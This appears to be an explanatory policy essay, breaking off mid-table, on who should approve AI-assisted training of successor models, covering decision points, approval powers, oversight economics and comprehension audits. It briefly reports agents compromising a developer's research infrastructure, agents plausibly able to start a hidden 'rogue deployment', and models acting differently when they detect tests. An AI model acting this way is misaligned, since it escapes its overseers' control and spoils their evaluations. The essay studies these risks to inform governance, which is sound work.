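# Who should approve AI-driven training of successor models

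## What AI-driven successor training is and where a decision could be taken

AI-driven successor training means training a new AI model with AI systems, rather than people, doing a large share of the design, coding, experiments or decisions. The developer intends the new model, called the successor, to replace or surpass the model that helps build it. When each generation helps build a more capable next one, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement, or full recursive self-improvement once people no longer take part.

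Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models or ones close to them, already use AI models to do part of the work of training their successors. So somebody has to decide whether a particular model may help train the next one. An approver is the person or body whose permission a developer would need before using a model this way. The steps that could need approval depend on how a model is developed.

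### How developers build a frontier model

A large language model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. Pre-training sets these weights. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. This repeats over trillions of words on many thousands of specialised chips, typically for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet very good at following instructions.

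Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. A grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method works best where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). This is probably much of the reason today's models are very good at writing code but much weaker at deciding what code is worth writing.

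In evaluation, staff and sometimes outside assessors test what the model can do, whether it has dangerous skills such as breaking into computer systems, and whether it behaves as its developer intends. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model within the company, including for research on the next model. Release gives customers access to the model or, for an open-weight model, lets anyone download the weights, after which nobody can recall them.

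The stages overlap. Developers save copies of a model during training so they can test or use a copy while training continues. They also do a lot of smaller-scale research around the main training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes staff designing improvements, writing tests, building infrastructure, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and incorporating successful ideas into a core run. A failure at any step can delay the rest. OpenAI sorts the work its staff delegate to AI into six phases, taken from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. "Decide" covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources, and it is the phase in which AI has so far done the least.

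### The range of AI involvement

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from using AI to generate hypotheses to having teams of artificial researchers do all of the work. Real cases now cover much of the range between those two extremes.

Near the bottom, an agent (an AI system that can take actions such as running programs) speeds up one piece of code. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52 times figure as a speed-up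 of real training, because the result depends heavily on how slow the starting code is. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

At a higher level of automation, an agent carries out a whole assignment. OpenAI calls a system a "research intern" if it can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026, the company announced that it had one.

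At the next level up, agents run a project. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much they could close the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

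In the most automated case, a system would pick the direction, plan its successor's training, launch and monitor the run, and judge whether the successor is fit to use. Nobody has built such a system. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that something close to it, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", will arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They place its arrival at roughly the point when a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all the human ones than have the world's best human team with no AI. A company could reach that point and still require a person's signature before every training run. The signature might not mean much, since a person can hold the formal right to decide without real control over what happens.

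### Where practice stands in late 2026

AI now does most of the coding at one leading developer and a large and growing part of the routine research at another. Anthropic wrote in June that "we are not there yet" on full recursive self-improvement, and it has still not occurred.

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

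OpenAI's evidence is about finished tasks, which is a better measure. The figures come from the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets them out:

| Research tasks at OpenAI | Completed with no human intervention |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
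| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% (August to mid-October) |

These are estimates, and OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so better models may not account for all of the rise. Agents working alone still failed more than half of the tasks in both time bands.

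There is less evidence on the "decide" phase, and it shows models doing less well. Anthropic chose 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had a second Claude judge whose next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, as Newsroom America reported. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and "decide whether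 to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

AI assistance already has a large effect on the overall pace of development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of unusually close access to the company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance tentatively accounts for some 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

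In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a doubling is more significant than it may sound next to the 80% of code. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. A model's capability depends on the computation used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the whole speed-up has to come from better methods, which must then improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times as much labour. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold increase in labour, with a lot of uncertainty. The calculation is very simple, but informal reports from Anthropic staff, at about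 twelvefold, are close to its result.

### One development cycle, five decision points

In this example, a frontier developer's best model is Model A, and the developer wants to build a successor, Model B, and then Model C. A decision point is a moment in this work when someone could require permission. The months below are invented, and real cycles vary.

| Month | Decision point | What happens | What a refusal would prevent |
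|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Allocating compute | Leaders reserve chips for B and for the experiments that A's agents will run | The project at its planned scale |
| 3 | Starting the training run | Staff launch B's training, with A writing much of the code and watching for faults | The existence of B |
| 7 | First internal use | Staff start working with an early copy of B | B acting inside the company's systems |
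| 8 | Use for research on the next model | B's agents begin designing and running experiments for C | B's contribution to C |
| 10 | Release | Customers get B | Public access to B |

A refusal at month 0 is the earliest and bluntest option, because nobody yet knows what B will be able to do. It also has to cover the chips as well as the model. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing for reinforcement learning and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI's interpretation is that researchers found other uses for the chips.

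The start of the training run is the easiest point to define, since a large run has a date and a very large cost. A run can still be interrupted after it starts. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. An approver at month 3 would therefore want the power to stop a run as well as to permit one.

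First internal use matters because the model begins to act on real systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, examines the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

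Using a model for research on the next one is the step that most directly makes successor training AI-driven. A waiting period, a fixed time during which a new model may not help to improve later ones, would apply here. But this step is hard to distinguish from first internal use. An engineer who asks B to fix a bug in the training software has, strictly speaking, put B to work on C. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track which permissions their AI systems hold and how much staff use AI in high-stakes decisions. Such records would at least give an approver some basis for distinguishing the two steps.

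The remaining option is release, when the public notices a model, but that is too late for a decision about successor training. By month 10 in the imagined cycle, B has been working on C for two months, and refusing to release B would neither undo that work nor stop B from continuing it. Internal use does come before release in practice. For example, Anthropic's chart of code output marks staff access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's launch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that companies hold unreleased models stronger than the public ones, and that the acceleration shows up only when one counts them. Outside judgement can also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed low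 catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published this finding on 5 November, sixteen weeks later.

The late check is still the natural place to guard against misuse by customers. Because sales pay for the next training run, a credible threat to block release might also make a company careful months earlier. But the threat weakens as a model becomes more valuable as a researcher than as a product, because the developer could use its best model internally without releasing it.

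### Five possible approvers

Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause in AI development would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The same goes for permission to train a successor, and there are five main candidates for adjudicator.

Company leaders already control the chips and know the plans, but they would be approving their own project. A board of directors, or the trust or controlling shareholder behind it, could overrule them on behalf of the owners or a stated mission. A safety team inside the company could hold a veto, perhaps alongside embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. A national regulator could make the training illegal without a licence. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules, though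 not specifically for a licence requirement. An international body could hold developers in several countries to the same rule, so that a cautious country does not simply give up the lead to a careless one.

Four criteria help in comparing them:

- Expertise: can the approver understand the evidence about the model and its training?
- Independence: can the approver refuse without losing money, a job or a race?
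- Legitimacy: do the people who would bear the risk have good reason to accept this approver's right to decide?
- Speed: does the answer arrive while it can still change what the developer does?

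## What approval authority consists of

Any of the five candidates could hold a lot of power over a training run or almost none, depending on what "approval" means. Approval authority is the recognised power to permit, refuse, attach conditions to or stop a step in successor training. An engineer with access to the power supply can end a run, but has the authority to do so only if the company or the law recognises that the decision is the engineer's to make. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026), which is about companies that use AI agents rather than companies that train models, adds that whoever holds final authority also has to justify the decision later.

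### Permission and the powers that resemble it

Proposals for overseeing AI developers involve at least seven different powers. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the holder does nothing.

| Power | What the holder can do | If the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | Allow a step before it begins | The step may not begin |
| Veto | Forbid a step before it begins | The step goes ahead |
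| Stop order | Halt a step under way | The step continues |
| Duty to notify (owed by the developer) | Learn that a step is coming | The step goes ahead |
| Advice | Recommend changes, or a refusal | The step goes ahead |
| Audit | Check afterwards whether the developer kept the rules | Breaches may go unnoticed |
| Liability after the fact | Make the developer pay for harm | The victims bear the cost |

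If the approver is slow, the developer loses time only under prior permission. A veto or a stop order can be just as final, but somebody has to notice the run and act in time, so neither is much use without a duty to notify. Advice, audit and liability might each make a developer more careful, but they are not approval authority.

Advising on a release is different from having the authority to approve it, though people often confuse the two. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines the proposal line by line and concludes that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is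 "not really a gate". OpenAI's reason for limiting CAISI to recommendations is that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise and should not depend on one gatekeeper. Khan considers this aim legitimate and thinks public disclosure plus liability would be workable for most of the framework, but not for catastrophes, which a lawsuit cannot undo.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks liability is not enough on its own. He argues for regulation as well, with no immunity for companies that comply (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). On that view, a developer could hold a valid approval for a training run and still owe damages for harm the resulting model caused.

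### Licensing a company or approving a run

A government could license the developer, approve each training run, or do both. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American law would treat "approval regulation", which requires a company to demonstrate safety before it may develop or market a product. Two of the paper's precedents split approval into separate permissions. The Federal Aviation Administration issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design and a production certificate for manufacturing copies of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it.

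The nuclear arrangement seems to fit successor training better. In the hypothetical cycle of Models A, B and C, the construction permit would apply at month 3, when B's training starts, and the operating licence at month 7 or 8, when B starts work inside the company. Refusing the operating licence would keep B away from the research on C, but B's weights would still exist and someone could steal them.

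A developer licence takes less work to administer than approval of each training run, because one decision covers many runs. It suits things that change slowly, such as security and internal controls. But the regulator cannot judge whether Model B is safe when it grants the licence, because B does not exist yet. Approval of each run can take B's test results into account, but it requires a new decision for every run and perhaps for every important saved copy. Legislators who propose permits for advanced AI have to choose one of these approaches or combine them.

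They also have to decide what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Under OpenAI's proposal, if CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this would make the requirement weakest when the agency was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. There is still a case for some deadline, because without one an understaffed agency could block a company indefinitely without issuing a decision that a court could review.

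### The choices that fix how strong an authority is

Two regulators with the power to refuse approval could still differ greatly in strength, depending on six choices: what triggers their authority, who must prove what, what evidence they may demand, what conditions they may set, how they enforce a refusal, and who hears appeals. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals to governments, addresses most of these choices, so it is a useful example.

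The rules would cover a company that trains models using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These thresholds are easy to check, but they do not depend on how much of the work AI did. Anthropic also expects the computation needed to train a dangerous model to fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

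The burden of proof probably has more effect than any other choice, because evidence about new models is often ambiguous. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Evidence like that would block a training run if the developer had to prove the run safe, but allow it if the regulator had to prove it dangerous. Anthropic's framework is closer to the second approach. An agency could act when it found one of four violations, such as a missing risk report or an independent evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. One optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

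Anthropic proposes that independent evaluators see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and receive reasonable answers to their questions. The right to see evidence is separate from the right to publish it. METR had only the first at Anthropic, since the company could redact what METR published. An approver can decide well on secret evidence, but the secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to check the approver. To address this, Khan proposes that companies file a confidential full version with a regulator and that someone other than the company settle disputes over redactions.

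An approver with the power to set conditions can do more than approve or reject a request. It could allow a new model to be used for safety testing but not for research on its successor, or allow a run only if the developer first fixes a security flaw. Without this power, an approver with moderate doubts has to either ignore them or stop the whole project.

Enforcement in Anthropic's framework ranges from fines to a ban on deploying further covered models and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Amodei went further in November with an outline for legislation. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), it would let government or licensed testers block internal training as well as releases.

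The rules for appeals determine whether a developer can continue while a dispute is in court. In one version of Anthropic's framework, the agency would have to sue and win before any remedy took effect, so the developer could continue in the meantime. In another, an urgent order would take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to state exactly when a developer acquires an "entitlement", a legal interest that the government cannot constitutionally remove without fair procedure. Otherwise, a company might argue halfway through a run that the first permission had already given it a right to finish.

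### Three hard cases

**A board that can dismiss the chief executive but isn't told when a training run starts has no approval authority over that run.** The approver is the chief executive, or whichever manager was responsible for launching the run. The board's power over that person can be considerable (OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023), but it cannot approve a run it doesn't know about. If the directors voted for the year's computing budget, they approved the allocation of chips at month 0, which is an earlier and less specific decision. Keeping the chief executive afterwards isn't approval either, because the run has already happened. The board would become an approver if the company had to notify it before each run and wait for its answer before starting.

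If a regulator has 60 days to object to a training run and says nothing, whether it has approved the run depends on the law. The only identifiable decision is the one the developer's leaders made. If the law requires written permission, the run is unapproved and illegal. If the law treats silence as consent, the run is legally approved, even if nobody at the regulator opened the file. American merger law takes a middle position, in which silence ends the waiting period but does not count as approval. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. If the agencies do nothing, the merger may go ahead, but they can still sue to undo it later.

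When a regulator doesn't respond to a plan, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator studied it and had no objection or never reviewed it. Requiring even a short signed decision would distinguish the two cases and give the public someone to hold responsible.

Suppose a coding agent tunes settings on a training run that people designed. For example, it might adjust the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. The people who launched the run approved it, and whoever let the agent change settings approved any change within the limits they set. If they set no limits, they still approved the changes, but this is a poor sort of approval because they didn't know what the changes would be. If the agent changed something outside its limits, nobody approved that change. The agent itself is not an approver, because no company rule or law gives it the right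 to decide.

It is less clear whether this run needed special approval. It probably did not under the definition of AI-driven successor training, because people did most of the design and made most of the decisions. If the agent had also written the training code, run 500 experiments and picked the best settings, AI might have done "a large share" of the work, but the definition does not specify how much that is.

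### Which human?

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on limits for AI development. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that AI must not replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This limit covers building new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies directly to successor training.

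"Explicit" approval means that a regulator's silence does not count. Read literally, "assistance" requires a person to help with the work as well as permit it. But explicit human approval could come from an engineer clicking "launch", a chief executive, a minister or a vote of an international council. These approvers answer to different bodies and have different things to lose by refusing. The signatories also wanted governments to register large training runs and developers to carry the burden of proof, but they did not name an approver.

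More recent statements have the same gap. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Every frontier developer could agree to that while keeping the decision for itself. A usable rule has to specify which office decides, what its holder must see before deciding, and what happens to the run if approval is refused.

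### Deciding what counts as AI-driven

An approver also needs a test for when its permission is required. Without one, neither developers nor courts can tell whether a developer has broken the rule. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as recursive self-improvement, and whether it would if the agent ran experiments and selected the best results. Lorica doubts that a ban would prohibit anything in particular until someone answers these questions. Amodei acknowledges the problem. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes him describing a spectrum from writing code that filters data to models that build their successors with no human intervention, and calling for "a principled way to draw a line" between the extremes.

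The most obvious trigger for requiring approval is AI's share of the work, but that share is hard to define and measure. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed public metrics for it, as well as for oversight of AI agents and the use of computing. Claude already writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, so a trigger of "mostly AI-written code" would cover practically everything the company does, while a trigger based on research decisions would cover very little. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence is not enough to measure automated AI research. Definitions can also take years. Khan points out that the US passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and still had no settled definition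 of a reportable incident four years later.

Another approach is to look at how capable the new model is. Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which would have to be measured. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested using pre-training loss, a score for how well a model predicts text. Kaplan likes it as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The score does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss any skills a model gains at that stage.

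A rule could also depend on what a model is used for. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable successors during the first 14 days after training. Safety and security work may continue during that time, and the company itself classifies each project. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record details of each computing job, such as its type, user and model, so that auditors could separate capabilities research from other work. They consider basic logging too easy to cheat, but estimate that extra checks could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade them.

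The simplest triggers don't require measuring AI's contribution. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton would allow companies to use only publicly released models for internal research, and anyone can check whether a model is public. Lorica is sceptical of a related idea, a compulsory period of public use before internal research, because ordinary customers may never reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools. The rule might also push companies to release models early.

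annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a more precise trigger. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a model's exact weights, and could then use that copy only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. The auditor could release one named copy early to deal with an emergency. This still requires a judgement about capability, because the rule covers only models substantially stronger than the last one to complete its wait. The developer makes that judgement first and faces a penalty if it turns out to be wrong.

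For an approver who has to start work soon, a recorded event such as a filed hash or the launch of a large run looks like the better trigger. It would catch some models that contribute little to their successors, but the approver would not have to work out how much AI had done just to know whether approval was required. It could examine that when deciding whether to approve.

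## Whether the approver can judge what it approves

Even if a law put the burden of proof on the developer and opened all its files to the approver, the approver might not understand them and would still have to decide. Economists have a fairly precise account of what tends to happen in that situation.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The two often belong to different people. Shareholders formally control the board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

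"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal, such as a board, who relies on an agent, such as management, to investigate several possible projects. At first the projects all look alike, and at least one would be very bad for the principal. Both then try to learn more. If the principal learns the facts, she picks the project she prefers. If she learns nothing, choosing for herself would be very risky, so she accepts the agent's proposal, which has some chance of suiting her too. The agent then has real authority over the decision without the right to make it.

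A simplified version fits the approval of a training run. Let *a* be the probability that the developer's proposal serves the public, and *E* the probability that the approver discovers the truth about it. An approver who discovers the truth decides well. One who doesn't accepts the proposal. The probability of a good decision is then

*E* + (1 − *E*)*a*

This is Aghion and Tirole's formula for the principal's payoff, except that it leaves out the cost of investigating and assumes the developer always knows its own best plan. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity.

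| Chance that the approver finds the truth (*E*) | Good decisions if *a* = 0.7 | Good decisions if *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Having an approver who learns nothing is exactly as good as having no approver. Expertise adds a benefit of *E*(1 − *a*), so it helps more when the developer is less reliable. At *E* = 0.5, it adds 0.15 with the less reliable developer and 0.05 with the more reliable one.

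The formula assumes that an informed approver chooses well, but an approver with a stake in the project might know everything and still approve a bad run. It also treats knowledge as all or nothing, whereas real evidence is partial and sometimes misleading. It uses a single *E* for good and bad proposals, though only the value for bad ones matters here, because approving a good proposal unread does no harm. If dangerous plans are harder to judge than safe ones, perhaps because the developer missed the danger too, the true benefit is smaller than the table suggests. Test results may not settle the matter either, since models may behave differently when they detect a test, as Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*.

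The most doubtful assumption is that an uninformed approver says yes. It holds in Aghion and Tirole's model because they set up the payoffs so that the principal prefers the agent's project to nothing. They point out that if one of the likely projects would do her real harm, she can refuse to sign until the agent produces verifiable evidence that rules that project out.

Successor training looks more like that second case. Suppose a good run is worth 1, a refusal is worth 0 and a bad run is worth −*L*. If *a* is 0.7, approving blind is worth 0.7 − 0.3*L* on average, which is negative once *L* is above about 2.3. So an approver who thinks a bad run would do more than 2.3 times as much harm as a good run does good should refuse until shown otherwise. This is the case for putting the burden of proof on the developer. But an approver who never learned anything would then also block every good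 run, and good runs are 70% of the total in this example.

### Why a developer might share less

A developer who expects to be overruled has a reason to say less. In Aghion and Tirole's extended model, the agent can give the principal information that makes it easier for her to investigate. An agent whose aims are close to hers gains from helping, because she will probably choose something he likes once she is informed. If their aims are far apart, he does better to keep quiet and hope to get his own way.

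Suppose the approver would find the truth half the time with the developer's full cooperation, but only a fifth of the time without it. Without cooperation, the share of good decisions falls from 0.85 to 0.76. That is still above the 0.70 baseline, but 60% of the benefit is lost. In the model, the principal could get more information by giving up the right to overrule the agent, but that would defeat the purpose of requiring approval.

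A better answer is to make disclosure compulsory. Aghion and Tirole assume that no contract can require the agent to share what he knows, but a law can require a developer to file test results and give access to its systems, and embedded evaluators could see some things for themselves. This would recover some of the lost information, but probably not the informal doubts of the people closest to the work, because a law cannot easily make a company volunteer a worry that nobody outside knows to ask about.

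Submitting a proposal late can also keep an approver ignorant. Aghion and Tirole show that the more urgent a decision is, the less carefully the principal investigates and the more likely she is to rubber-stamp it. They suggest, without working it out formally, that a late proposal could signal that the agent's aims differ from hers. An approver might therefore reasonably give the most scrutiny to training plans that arrive in the week before launch.

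### Whether anyone at the developer understands the work

Most of what an approver learns comes from the developer's staff, so the approver can't know much that the staff don't. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. AI systems could weaken both by producing more work than people can check and by taking over the work that used to give people detailed knowledge.

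Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that this is already happening. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite Anthropic's estimate that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. This definition doesn't require the person to understand the result.

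An AI agent has no formal authority over a training run, but it could gain real authority if no one checks its choices. For example, an engineer might accept its code unread, a manager might accept the engineer's summary, and the approver might accept the manager's. The approver would then have signed off on a choice that no human had examined.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for evidence of declining attention in open-source AI projects, whose records are public. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. The data cover 224 organisations and 54,000 to 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter.

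- Among changes with no detectable AI use, the share that got at least one human review stayed at about 80%.
- Human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate for those changes, and to 36% for changes with traceable AI use.
- For accounts that used automation to submit 300 or more changes in a quarter, the share that got a human review fell from about 50% to under 30%. In projects active throughout the period it fell to about 40%.

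People were still reviewing most code, but they commented less on each line. Regular contributors were also submitting more code, with a median increase of 183%. If reviewers had written as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code, the comment rate would have fallen to roughly 35% of its earlier level, which is close to what happened. This rough comparison suggests that reviewers are overloaded rather than losing interest. However, comments are only a proxy for understanding, and frontier developers may review their code quite differently from open-source projects.

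Automation could also make oversight easier. AI agents leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which employees would not accept. Chan and colleagues therefore leave open whether automation will widen or narrow the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved.

### What a comprehension audit tests

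Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors test the staff's understanding. The auditors would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe, and question the staff responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much as in a thesis defence. The staff could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions, and they would get too little notice to cram.

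Somebody on the team must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its main decisions, but good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results is enough. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since the whole field has trouble explaining that.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a gap, or fail. After a failure, the developer would have to pause all releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until the team gained the understanding it lacked. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything. The rules would protect individuals from punishment, since people who fear for their jobs are more likely to bluff.

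Auditors could check only a sample of contributions. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits would give a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits. Random sampling is therefore good at detecting a general collapse of understanding but poor at finding one badly understood component in an otherwise careful company. To find that component, auditors would have to look where there are warning signs.

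Nobody has tried this yet at a frontier developer. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a first pilot of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in total, plus 150 hours from the developer's staff. That is a small commitment by industry standards. Finding the auditors may be harder, because they would need to be as expert as the staff they question and independent of the developer. The few existing evaluators rely largely on developers' voluntary cooperation, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

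Passing an audit would not make a project safe either. Under the proposed grading rules, an error of scientific judgement leads to recommendations and does not count as a failure of comprehension, so a team that fully understood its experiment but drew a bad conclusion from it could still pass. A pass would mostly show an approver that someone at the company can give explanations worth listening to.

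### How well experts and models judge research plans

The approver still has to decide whether the plan is good. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* tested how well people and AI models do a similar task, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals.

Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about what chance would give. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements they made with strong confidence after discussion.

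The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers agree with the recorded preference in 77% of these clearer cases. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed in 60%, and the weakest in about 41%. With so few pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. None of the other models scored clearly above chance.

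Some of the models' errors would worry an approver. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. In an approval process, the developer would write much of the submission, so it would have a lot of influence over which question a plan seemed to answer.

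The preferences recorded in TASTE are only opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which turned out well. The test also covers the quality of research ideas, not the safety of training runs. Some safety questions are easier, such as whether a model can break into a given network, because someone can try it. Others, such as whether a new training method will make a model harder to control, are probably at least as hard as anything in TASTE.

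In another test, *rTaste* (2026) asked models to read a new paper, propose five cheap first experiments, predict the outcomes and choose among their own proposals. The models were worse at judging the proposals than at making them.

If that pattern holds, AI will help developers produce plans sooner than it helps approvers assess them. Relying on AI reviewers could also bias an approver's assessment. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 newer models, and only three had become stronger. One was the tendency of AI judges to prefer their own output, so a regulator that used a developer's model to evaluate that model's work could expect a lenient review.

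Human experts look like the better judges for now, but not good enough for an approver to rely on just one. The TASTE figures suggest asking several experts, having them argue before they vote, and recording each one's confidence.

### What each approver can know

The five candidates would start from very different positions. The table gives the usual case for each, but a particular company or law could change any entry.

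| Approver | Access to the project | Skill to judge it | View of other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
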